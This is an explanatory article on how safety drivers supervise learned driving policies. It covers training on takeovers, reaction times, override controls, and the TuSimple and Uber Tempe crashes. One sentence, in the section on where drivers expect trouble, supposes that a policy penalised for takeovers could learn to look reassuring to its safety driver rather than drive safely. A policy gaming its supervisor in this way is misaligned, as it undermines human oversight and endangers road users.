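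Li and colleagues then tested the policy on a second campus route that it had not driven in training. The vehicle steered round an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through an intersection with heavy traffic. These individual manoeuvres show that the policy could handle some unfamiliar places, but without the number of runs or takeovers, they give no failure rate.

The accompanying simulations give a better idea of what the human contributed to safety. Even with a person supervising, H-DSAC had about 32 collisions in 50,000 training steps. A related method without a person had about 7,440 in a million steps, or nearly 12 times as many per step.

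The two real-vehicle experiments took place on a private road (Kendall and colleagues) and on campus roads (Li and colleagues), not on ordinary public streets. Li and colleagues do not say whether the general public could drive on the campus roads.

### Takeovers from public roads

Wayve's cars have driven on London's public roads since 2020 with legally required safety drivers, according to Ingenia. Wayve's job advertisement describes these drivers as running experiments on the road and reporting back to research and development staff. A driver's report can give the reason for a takeover, much as the "undo" command did in 2018. The advertisement does not explain how engineers label a takeover or turn it into a training example.

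There will probably be too many takeovers for people to review one by one. Just Auto's *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* describes plans to put Wayve-powered vehicles on Uber's network in twelve markets, with a Nissan Leaf in Tokyo to follow later in 2026.

Ren and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with the Chinese carmaker Changan, describe an automated method for processing takeovers from supervised production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each takeover triggers a recording of the sensor data, the policy's plans and the human's driving, from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Many takeovers therefore probably involved a missed turn rather than an imminent collision.

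The policy plans six seconds ahead and revises its plan ten times a second. In the six seconds before a takeover, the recorded path combines the driving that worried the human with the human's response. Copying that path would teach the policy to repeat the mistake and then correct it. Ren and colleagues look for a better path to copy:

1. They move the human's correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds, which gives five alternatives. If a shifted path starts at a speed or heading too different from the car's own, they replace it with a slightly altered copy of the recorded path.
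2. They add the policy's own 32 proposed paths and three random variations of each, in case the takeover was unnecessary.
3. A separate network, the scorer, rates all the candidates. In normal driving and after takeovers, it learns to favour paths close to the recorded one. Before takeovers, it learns to rate the recorded path lower than the alternatives.
4. The best candidate replaces the recorded path only within six seconds before a takeover, and only if its score is higher by more than 0.1.
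5. The part of the policy that plans paths then trains on the revised examples.

The random variations and the scorer are necessary because a correction can become wrong when it is shifted earlier. When a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts a right turn two seconds early, it turns 20 metres before the corner. Some of the shifted paths left the drivable area in a night-time turn and on a curved ramp.

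For the test, Ren and colleagues reconstructed scenes from other takeover recordings and let the retrained policies drive through them in simulation. A run succeeded if the policy produced valid paths and avoided other road users, obstacles and kerbs. These are the success rates over all 587 valid scenes and for three of the five types:

| Training | All scenes | Another vehicle cuts in | Obstacle with oncoming traffic | Left turn across traffic |
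|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 70.9% | 86.9% | 40.8% | 42.6% |
| Copying the recorded path | 75.3% | 84.9% | 38.8% | 63.8% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 81.6% | 92.7% | 51.0% | 72.3% |

The percentages correspond to 416 successful scenes for the original policy, 442 for the policy that copied the recordings and 479 for the one trained on the revised examples. Copying the recordings helped overall, so even imperfect takeovers contained useful information. The copying policy did worse than the original in two types of scene, but only by five scenes out of 245 and one out of 49, which could easily be chance.

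These results come from simulations of scenes recorded on real roads. The other road users followed their recorded paths and could not react to the retrained policy. Ren and colleagues report no comparison on the road, so the results don't show whether the retrained policy would need fewer takeovers there.

### What an early takeover hides

Suppose a policy lets the car drift towards a parked van but would straighten up half a metre away from it. The safety driver doesn't know this and steers away at one metre. The recording looks the same as it would if the car had been about to hit the van.

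After a takeover, nobody knows what the policy would have done to the car's course had the driver not stepped in, and training methods treat this missing outcome differently. In Kendall and colleagues' method, a policy that drifts and is taken over loses all later reward, as it would after a real failure. Li and colleagues' method gives the policy's action a value of −1. Training on many such takeovers could make a policy timid, so that it leaves wide gaps and brakes unnecessarily. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the scorer choose one of the policy's own plans, but nobody can check that choice against what would have happened on the road.

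Engineers can put the policy back in control of the car in a reconstructed scene and see whether it recovers. This works well for a parked van but less well for a cyclist, because the recorded cyclist may have responded to the safety driver's braking, and in the reconstruction would move the same way even if the policy didn't brake.

Ending a run early can help a policy learn. Kendall and colleagues found that a conservative rule for ending episodes produced a better policy in their simulator. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the signal arrived closer to the mistake. The simulator applied its rule consistently, but one safety driver may take over at a metre and another at half a metre. Training then treats the difference between the drivers as a difference in the policy's driving.

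### What a late takeover costs

The faster a car is going, the more room a safety driver gives up by waiting to take over. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 30 metres away needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Leaving reaction time aside, a safety driver who brakes immediately stops with 16 metres to spare, while one who waits a second to see whether the policy will brake stops with about 2 metres to spare. After another quarter of a second, the car can no longer stop in time. At 10 km/h, the same car would cover less than 3 metres in that second and stop in about half a metre. Kendall and colleagues' speed limit is therefore part of the reason their safety driver could wait until the car was beyond recovery, a practice that would be much more dangerous on a city street.

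A late takeover can also be a poor example to copy. The recording is good evidence that the policy failed, but it shows the human making an emergency stop when an attentive driver would have slowed down earlier. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, argue that for this reason, training only on what happens after a takeover leaves a policy with small safety margins.

One method, developed with the carmaker Xiaomi, also trains on the second before each takeover. No human demonstrates a better action during that second, so the method uses written instructions instead. The policy writes a short instruction before it drives, and it is trained to write, for example, that it should stop now to avoid a collision. Because it has already learned to follow such instructions, the earlier warning makes it brake earlier. Further training in reconstructed takeover scenes rewards the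 policy for staying close to the expert's path and avoiding collisions. In simulation, the average time to collision was 11.76% longer than with the baseline policy.

In those tests, a computer program with perfect information about the simulated traffic decided when to take over, for example when it predicted a collision within one second. *TakeAD* (2025) also relies on a rule-based program with perfect perception. Such programs are useful for comparing training methods because they don't get tired or nervous, but for the same reason the results are weak evidence about training on takeovers by people.

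Ren and colleagues' recordings come from people, and their tests give a rough idea of how late people act. When corrections could start at most half a second earlier than the real ones, the policy succeeded in 75.3% of scenes. Its success rate rose only to 75.9% with a limit of 1.5 seconds, but reached 81.5% with a limit of 2.5 seconds. This suggests that some corrections should have started at least two seconds sooner. But the larger shifts also gave the scorer more paths to choose from, and the paper gives no margin of error for these figures.

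### Where drivers expect trouble

Safety drivers take over more readily in some places than in others. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous mistake on one in every 100 passes through a large roundabout, and equally often on a quiet side street. Drivers know the roundabout's bad reputation and take over on ten of every 100 passes. On the side street they trust the car and catch only half of its mistakes. After 1,000 passes through each place, the log contains 100 takeovers from the roundabout and five from the side street, although the policy made dangerous mistakes equally often in both.

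This log would supply 20 times as many training examples from the roundabout, most of them from acceptable driving. The percentages that Ren and colleagues report for navigation, lane changes and obstacles also show what people interrupted, which may differ from what the policy did badly. Their test scenes came from takeovers too, so a mistake that drivers consistently failed to notice would be missing from both the training and test data. For the same reason, takeover counts are unreliable evidence of readiness.

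Developers can make the problem worse by penalising a policy for every takeover. Huang and colleagues do this in simulation to teach the policy to need fewer takeovers, because long periods of supervision exhaust people. In a real car, the policy could reduce its penalties by driving in a way that looks reassuring to the safety driver, even if a less familiar manoeuvre would be safer.

One remedy is to review randomly chosen stretches of driving in which nobody took over. The sample has to be large, because crews missed only about five mistakes in 1,000 passes through the side street. Reviewers who checked 100 passes would probably find no missed mistakes, while 400 passes would contain about two on average. Recording the driver's reason for each takeover helps with the opposite problem, because engineers can then separate precautions from corrections.

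### The report about Tesla's test drivers

In October 2024, Business Insider reported on Project Rodeo, a team of Tesla test drivers. The team trained to push the limits of Tesla's Full Self-Driving and Autopilot software, according to The Drive's summary of the report, *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*. A more serious claim, that Tesla instructed some test drivers to delay takeovers, also comes from Business Insider's reporting.

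A team can push software to its limits by choosing difficult junctions or bad weather and still have safety drivers take over early. Telling safety drivers to wait before taking over is different because it reduces the margin for error in every situation, including for pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part. It would also be the opposite of Argo AI's "no heroes" policy.

The claim that Tesla told its drivers to delay takeovers is plausible, since late takeovers provide more information about a policy's failures. But that doesn't establish what Tesla told its drivers, how many of them received the instruction or how long they were supposed to wait. Tesla's written training material could show this, as could logs of how close its cars came to other road users before each takeover. Without such records or a detailed account from the company, the instruction remains an allegation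 in a press report.

A developer can simulate the obstacles, as Kelly and colleagues did, to collect late corrections without asking safety drivers to delay taking over when the car approaches a real pedestrian.

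## How quickly can a safety driver correct a wrong action?

Dixit, Chand and Nair found in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that trained safety drivers in California took control an average of 0.83 seconds after a warning from the test vehicle. A learned driving policy can also make a mistake without any warning, and the driver must then notice it before reacting. Whether the driver can correct it in time depends on how quickly the error develops, the car's speed and the space around it. A quick reaction doesn't help if the driver has stopped watching the road, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

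### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the policy starts steering towards a parked lorry. A successful takeover then has five steps, some of which can overlap:

1. The safety driver notices that the car is going the wrong way.
2. The driver decides that the policy won't correct itself in time.
3. The driver's hands move to the wheel, or a foot moves to the brake.
4. The driver turns or presses hard enough for the vehicle to drop the policy's commands.
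5. The steering, brakes and tyres change the car's movement.

A display of the planned path can help with the first step, because it may reveal a wrong turn before the car begins it. A co-driver who reads out the plan gives the same warning without drawing the driver's eyes from the road. *From Awareness to Intent* (Liu and He, 2026) tested head-up displays with 48 participants in a driving simulator, in situations where the automation missed a hazard and gave no alert. Its analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. However, if a policy has missed a pedestrian, its planned path may look normal on a screen, so the driver still has to compare the plan with the road.

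Deciding whether to intervene is harder to speed up. FreightWaves' *‘That guy was nuts!’* describes a ride in a self-driving truck developed by TuSimple. As the truck began a wide right turn into a driveway, an SUV passed it on the right, and the safety driver braked hard without waiting to see whether the software would stop the truck. He thought it probably would have. Crews can reduce this deliberation by agreeing on a rule before the run, such as braking whenever the vehicle has not begun to slow by a certain point, which the co-driver can call out.

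Keeping the hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake shortens the third step. A lower test speed shortens none of the driver's steps, but the car covers less ground while the driver completes them. (A remote driver has the further problem of delay in the data link.)

### How far the car travels in the meantime

On a straight road, suppose a policy suddenly steers left with a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s², and the driver's correction takes effect 0.8 seconds later. By then the car has moved sideways by

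½ × 2 m/s² × (0.8 s)² = 0.64 m

Suppose a learned policy wrongly steers a car left with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², and the safety driver takes 0.8 seconds to respond. By then the car has moved 0.64 metres to the left and is moving sideways at 1.6 metres per second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it had 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it is still in its lane. If the driver steers back at 4 m/s², the sideways movement takes another 0.4 seconds to stop and carries the car a further 0.32 metres. The total of 0.96 metres puts the left side of the car about 11 centimetres over the line. Doubling the delay to 1.6 seconds would quadruple the distance the car moves before the driver responds, to 2.56 metres.

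Braking takes more room. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs

20 m/s × 1 s + (20 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 7 m/s²) = 20 m + 28.6 m ≈ 49 m

If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car is still travelling at about 42 km/h when it reaches an obstacle 49 metres away. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car stops in only about 17 metres if the driver reacts in one second and brakes equally hard.

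Lower speed also makes steering errors milder. For a given steering angle, lateral acceleration grows roughly with the square of speed. An angle that produces 2 m/s² at 10 m/s would produce about 8 m/s² at 20 m/s, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

The same arithmetic gives the time between the start of an error and the last moment a correction can take effect. The values below are illustrations, not measurements. In the steering examples, which use the lane, car and countersteering described above, the correction must keep the car in its lane. In the braking examples, it must stop the car before the obstacle.

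| Policy's error | Time available | Can a ready driver correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts sideways at 0.2 m/s² | 2.8 s | Usually |
| Steers wrongly at 2 m/s² | 0.75 s | Only with a very quick reaction |
| Steers wrongly at 5 m/s² | 0.4 s | Very unlikely |
| Doesn't brake for a stationary car 100 m ahead, at 20 m/s | 3.6 s | Usually, if the driver realises that the policy won't brake |
| Doesn't brake for a pedestrian who steps out 35 m ahead, at 20 m/s | 0.3 s | Very unlikely |
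| Doesn't brake for a pedestrian who steps out 35 m ahead, at 10 m/s | 2.8 s | Usually |

Slow errors give the safety driver more time but are harder to notice. A sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² moves the car only 10 centimetres in the first second, which looks like normal driving. Fast errors are obvious but may be over before the driver can act. A late correction can still reduce the harm, because a car that has crossed into an empty lane can be steered back and late braking lowers the speed of an impact. If a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, a human driver would probably hit them too, so only a policy that had already slowed down would avoid the collision.

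### Ways to override the software

Turning the steering wheel is the most direct way to correct a steering error. A sensor measures the torque, or twisting force, that the driver applies, and the vehicle stops following the policy's steering commands once the torque passes a threshold. If the threshold is low, a bump or a resting hand may accidentally end automated control. A high threshold delays the correction because the driver must first overcome the steering motor's resistance, and the driver may then turn too far when that resistance suddenly stops.

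Pressing the brake pedal ends automated control and slows the car in one movement. Overriding with the accelerator is less intuitive. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* examined phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, in a simulator experiment with 32 participants. Pressing the accelerator would have overridden the braking, but 25 of them did not manage it, even though half of the 32 had received the kind of information found in vehicle manuals. A safety driver can practise this response, and needs to if the policy may brake sharply in front of other traffic.

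A driver can press a button to end automated control without touching the wheel or pedals, which is convenient for a planned handover. The button is a poor first choice in an emergency because it neither steers nor slows the car, so the driver still has to make the correction after pressing it. Cutting electrical power to the equipment that carries out the computer's commands can work even when the software has frozen, but engineers have to make sure that the driver's own steering and brakes keep working afterwards.

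Any of these methods can leave the driver unsure what the software controls. If turning the wheel ends automated steering but leaves automated speed control on, the car may keep accelerating while the driver believes that the software is off. A driver may also let go of the wheel in the mistaken belief that the software is on.

In an experiment described in *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, all participants received a sound and a visual warning when the automation disengaged, but half reported not seeing the visual one. More than three-quarters accelerated and steered after taking over instead of braking. When the researchers asked later, a third of these drivers thought they had braked. The researchers concluded that regulators should consider limiting the speed of automated driving when a human is the backup. The results are also a reason to give every mode change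 in a test vehicle a distinct sound and to let the driver take back steering, braking and acceleration with one action.

### Measured reaction times

Published takeover times are measured to different end points. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the research, cites the international standard ISO 21959, which measures from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers end the measurement when the driver's hands return to the wheel, others when the driver presses a button. The review uses the driver's first conscious input. None of these measurements includes the time the car then takes to change course.

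Dixit and colleagues used the reports that companies had to file with the California DMV for road tests between September 2014 and November 2015. California counted the time from when the vehicle alerted the test driver to a failure until the driver took manual control. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave precise times. Other companies gave upper limits, such as "less than one second", if they reported times at all.

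| Company | Takeovers after system failures | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 165 | 0.83 s | 0.53 s |
| Mercedes-Benz | 487 | 0.84 s | 0.90 s |

The averages are nearly identical and close to the 0.82 seconds that an earlier study measured for braking in test vehicles. But the times varied widely, and at Mercedes-Benz the standard deviation is larger than the average. One standard deviation above the average is 1.36 seconds for Google and 1.74 seconds for Mercedes-Benz. Before any countersteering, the 2 m/s² steering error would move a car sideways by 1.8 metres in 1.36 seconds and by 3 metres in 1.74 seconds. A test plan based on the average time would therefore underestimate the danger of slower takeovers.

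Nearly all of these takeovers took place on streets. Drivers took 1 second on average to react in the 13 highway takeovers, but 13 is too few to show whether drivers react more slowly on highways. Reaction times also rose slightly as each company's cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust in the technology. This is possible, but the correlations of 0.12 and 0.16 each account for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times, and the company reports contain no measure of trust.

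These figures are old, and California no longer collects them in the same way. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), which analysed the reports from 2015 to 2017, notes that only early versions of the annual report required manufacturers to give takeover times.

*Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* (2021) describes an experiment that caused a steering error on purpose and varied the position of the driver's hands. The 61 participants drove on a closed track at up to 110 km/h. The researchers modified a Jeep Cherokee with a prototype Level 2 system to simulate hands-free steering and added safety equipment that let the experimenter keep control. Whether participants had their hands on or off the wheel significantly affected their ability to control the vehicle. This is good evidence for keeping the hands on or near the wheel,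 because the participants drove a real vehicle at realistic speeds.

In another part of the simulator experiment with 32 people, the automated steering reached its limits in a bend, and none of the participants managed to stay in their lane. The researchers identified the time drivers need to bring their hands back to the wheel, or "hands-on time", as a separate part of the reaction. Including this time, steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. A steering error that accelerates a car sideways at 2 m/s² would move it 1.4 to 3 metres in that time.

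*Controllability of Partially Automated Driving functions* (2015) compared a system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel for ten seconds with one that allowed 120 seconds. Most drivers kept their hands on the wheel even with the second system, so a study that compares only the rules may miss the effect of actual hand position. A test manager who wants safety drivers to keep their hands near the wheel should therefore check the cabin video as well as the written procedure.

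A driver can take over quickly and still steer poorly. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that a person's eyes continuously guide their hands in ordinary driving, and that automatic steering interrupts this link. The paper cites an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues, in which drivers strayed further sideways and came closer in time to a collision after taking over from automatic steering.

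Apart from the California reports, these studies mostly concern driver assistance and people without a safety driver's training. Safety drivers probably do better because they expect errors and have practised correcting them, but it is unclear how much better because the California reports contain no comparable steering faults.

### Errors that come without an alert

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* defines a silent failure as one in which the vehicle gives the driver no explicit alert. The software may have malfunctioned, reached a limit it cannot detect, or misclassified something on the road. The paper cites a 2016 crash in which a Tesla failed to identify a truck. It would also be a silent failure if a learned policy chose the wrong lane with high confidence.

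The California average does not apply to silent failures because it was measured from the alert, when the vehicle had already detected the failure and told the driver to act. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the problem and decide to act without an alert, and the error may have no clear starting point.

For example, a policy may fail to brake for an obstacle. At 20 m/s, a gentle stop at 2.5 m/s² would start 80 metres before the obstacle. A driver who needs one second to move and then brakes at 7 m/s² must start to act at about 49 metres. The car covers the 31 metres in between in just under 1.6 seconds. In that time, the driver has to notice that the car isn't braking and rule out that the policy is only braking late. With an alert at 80 metres, the driver would know immediately that the policy had not braked and was not going to.

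The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study of silent failures in which automation switched off without warning and 75% of participants could not prevent the car from leaving its lane. The review also concludes that paying attention to the road does not guarantee a timely response. Explicit takeover requests work better, especially if they combine several signals such as sound and light, but a vehicle can only give one if it detects the problem.

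Trained safety drivers catch some silent errors. In the reports that Dixit and colleagues analysed, Google listed 69 takeovers that its test drivers had initiated for safety. Google replayed these situations in a simulator and concluded that 13 would have ended in a collision without the takeover. The other 56 involved other safety problems, such as the car misreading a traffic light or not yielding properly to a pedestrian. Drivers can therefore correct errors in time on public roads, but the list doesn't show how often they were too late or how long they took.

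### The TuSimple crash near Tucson

On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck was travelling at 65 miles per hour (105 km/h) on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer on board. When they tried to switch on the ADS, the truck veered left and struck a concrete barrier. Nobody was injured.

TuSimple described the crash in a report to the American road safety regulator, NHTSA. Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduced the text in a blog post, *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022). According to the company, the ADS was not working because its computer unit had not been initialised (started up and made ready for use). When the crew tried to engage the ADS anyway, the uninitialised vehicle control unit turned the steering to the left. The safety driver took control and steered, but only after the left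 front tyre and the panel behind it had touched the barrier. The contact scuffed the tyre and damaged a radar unit.

NHTSA requires companies to submit crash reports whether or not they have verified the information, so this is the company's account, not an independent investigator's.

According to an internal TuSimple report described in the Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system, and the truck executed a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. The software should have erased the command. At 65 miles per hour, a truck covers more than four kilometres in that time, so the command was probably meant for a different stretch of road.

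*TuSimple's Self-Driving Semi Truck Crash Veers Into Renewed Scrutiny* (DeMattia, 2022) describes a video of the crash in which the steering wheel jerks left and the truck narrowly misses a pickup while the driver steers frantically to the right. DeMattia writes that the truck had almost reached the barrier by the time the driver reacted. Koopman thinks the driver reacted as quickly as anyone could realistically hope. Both can be right, because even a good reaction may come too late when a truck turns sharply at that speed. Whether the error would involve another road user depended on the pickup's position.

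TuSimple grounded its autonomous fleet and reviewed the crash. It then changed the system so that the ADS could no longer try to engage unless it was fully functional. The company called the review independent in a statement quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), but internal in a March 2023 announcement.

### The dispute over "human error"

TuSimple blamed the crew, telling NHTSA in its report that human error had caused a failed attempt to engage the system. It said publicly that the two operators had not completed all the steps for safe re-engagement. According to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*, chief executive Xiaodi Hou told analysts that he took responsibility and that the crash involved a "correctable flaw", but still insisted that the cause was human error. The company also said this was the first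 road incident it had been responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Koopman, told the Wall Street Journal that this explanation was misleading because the automated system had turned the wheel. They named three safeguards that would have prevented the crash:

- The driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly.
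- The truck should not obey commands that are even a few hundredths of a second old.
- The system should never allow such a sharp turn at 65 miles per hour.

In his blog post, Koopman adds that people never follow procedures perfectly, so a company should not rely on a procedure alone to prevent something this dangerous. He asks whether the two people in the cab had a checklist to complete together before engaging the system. He also calls the case a "moral crumple zone", meaning that a person absorbs the blame for a failure of the technology. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* likewise lists the crash among those that faulty software caused.

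The two sides largely agree on what happened. The truck would probably have stayed in its lane if the crew had completed the start-up steps, or if the software had deleted the old command or refused to engage. TuSimple's remedy strongly supports the critics, because the company changed the system to make the crew's mistake harmless. "Human error" accurately describes the trigger but doesn't explain why a missed step could send a truck across a motorway.

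TuSimple's choice of words also affects how the crash would be counted. The company argued that it did not have to report the crash because the ADS had not been operating in the 30 seconds before the contact. *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA*, a local news report by Contreras, repeated the claim, saying that the self-driving features had been disengaged for about 30 seconds. A reader could easily conclude that the driver had been steering, but a control unit belonging to the automated system had turned the wheel. The crash is also weak evidence of how well TuSimple's software could judge traffic, because the command was out of date before the truck carried it out.

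People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that turning the steering wheel did not always shut off TuSimple's self-driving system, and that managers had dismissed safety drivers' concerns about it. A company spokesman replied that TuSimple sought out and reviewed such concerns. There is no public evidence that this fault contributed to the Tucson crash. If the fault existed, though, safety drivers could not have relied on turning the wheel to take control.

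The change that TuSimple reported to NHTSA corresponds to the first of the three safeguards. It might not stop an old or wrong command that reached the steering after a normal start. A limit on steering at high speed would stop such a command whatever its source, and would also give a safety driver time to correct some errors that would otherwise happen too fast.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, opened what it called a safety compliance investigation in May 2022. The following March, TuSimple (2023) announced that the agency had closed the investigation without penalties. The company also said NHTSA had not opened its own investigation, although press reports in 2022 had described NHTSA as taking part. The lack of a penalty does not establish what caused the crash. By March 2023, TuSimple had softened its position and acknowledged that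 its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*.

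## Why do safety drivers stop watching the road?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber prototype car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had spent about five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, found that her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The car logged what its software did and filmed the person in the driver's seat, so investigators could compare the two records.

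### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own automated driving system (ADS) to a 2017 Volvo XC90. The car was on its second lap of an 18-kilometre test route, travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and the ADS had been in control for 19 minutes.

| Seconds before impact | What the ADS did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
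| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Switched to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Switched to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and held back braking for one second without an alert | Kept looking down |
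| About 1 | Still held back braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Lost control of the steering to the safety driver | Turned the wheel left |
| 0 | Struck Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

The ADS detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's category and recorded positions, but discarded those positions whenever the category changed. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an object in the "other" category would stay where it was. Neither prediction included her walking across the road. The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could have extrapolated her movement if it had consistently tracked her as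 a pedestrian.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set. In such emergencies, the automated driving system (ADS) delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the ADS braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber's design therefore relied most on the safety driver in emergencies where the car gave little or no warning.

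An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of collision. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped the car in time, and that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. These figures look cautious, because at the car's speed, and with the braking that police measured on that road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop. That leaves roughly 2.6 seconds before braking had to start. By the time the safety driver looked up, even instant full braking could not have stopped the car in time.

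The safety driver told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Scripps News, but nothing would have blocked the driver's view. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the car's forward video, where Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away, though the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, which made the colleague easier to spot.

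### What Uber's rules required and what its drivers did

Uber's written procedure told safety drivers to watch the road and the ADS, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, take over in emergencies, and report unusual events on a tablet. Training lasted at least three weeks. On a closed course, trainees practised with motorised dummies that behaved like jaywalking pedestrians, a hazard for which Uber's software had no goal. The safety driver in Tempe had completed this training and had since driven the route 73 times with the ADS in control.

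In June 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried a safety driver and a co-driver who logged events. In September and October 2017, after installing tablets for logging events, Uber gave both jobs to the safety driver. Uber told the NTSB that this let it increase the number of test vehicles. Logging an event while the car was moving took only one or two touches on the tablet, but the safety driver now had to look away from the road to do it.

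The tablet also gave safety drivers a legitimate reason to look towards the middle of the dashboard. The safety driver in Tempe told investigators that she had been using it just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, it probably missed others. Uber also encouraged its drivers to report colleagues, but after it removed the co-driver, no colleague was in the car to see a phone. The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any recording of this safety driver before the crash. She had received a reward for her overall performance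 in the last quarter of 2017.

A review of the crash trip alone would have revealed that the safety driver was not consistently watching the road. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, during the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. At the speed limit there, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

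She could still respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the tablet warned her that the ADS was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But the car gave no warning of the failure that preceded Herzberg's death until it was too late, and only someone watching the road could have caught it.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. The division also had no formal safety plan or fatigue policy, and it followed its drug-testing policy only sporadically.

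### The emergency brakes Uber had switched off

A standard XC90 warns of a collision ahead and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't respond. Uber had set these functions to switch off whenever its automated driving system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brake unit to prioritize commands if it received them from both systems.

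For the investigation, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, with different speeds and angles. With automatic braking and no response from a driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car could avoid her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

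Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain supports Volvo's result. The same model of car, driven at the speed of the crash towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had solved both technical problems by December 2018, nine months after the crash. It moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command took priority.

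### Who was responsible?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency looks for causes to prevent further accidents, and by regulation does not assign fault.

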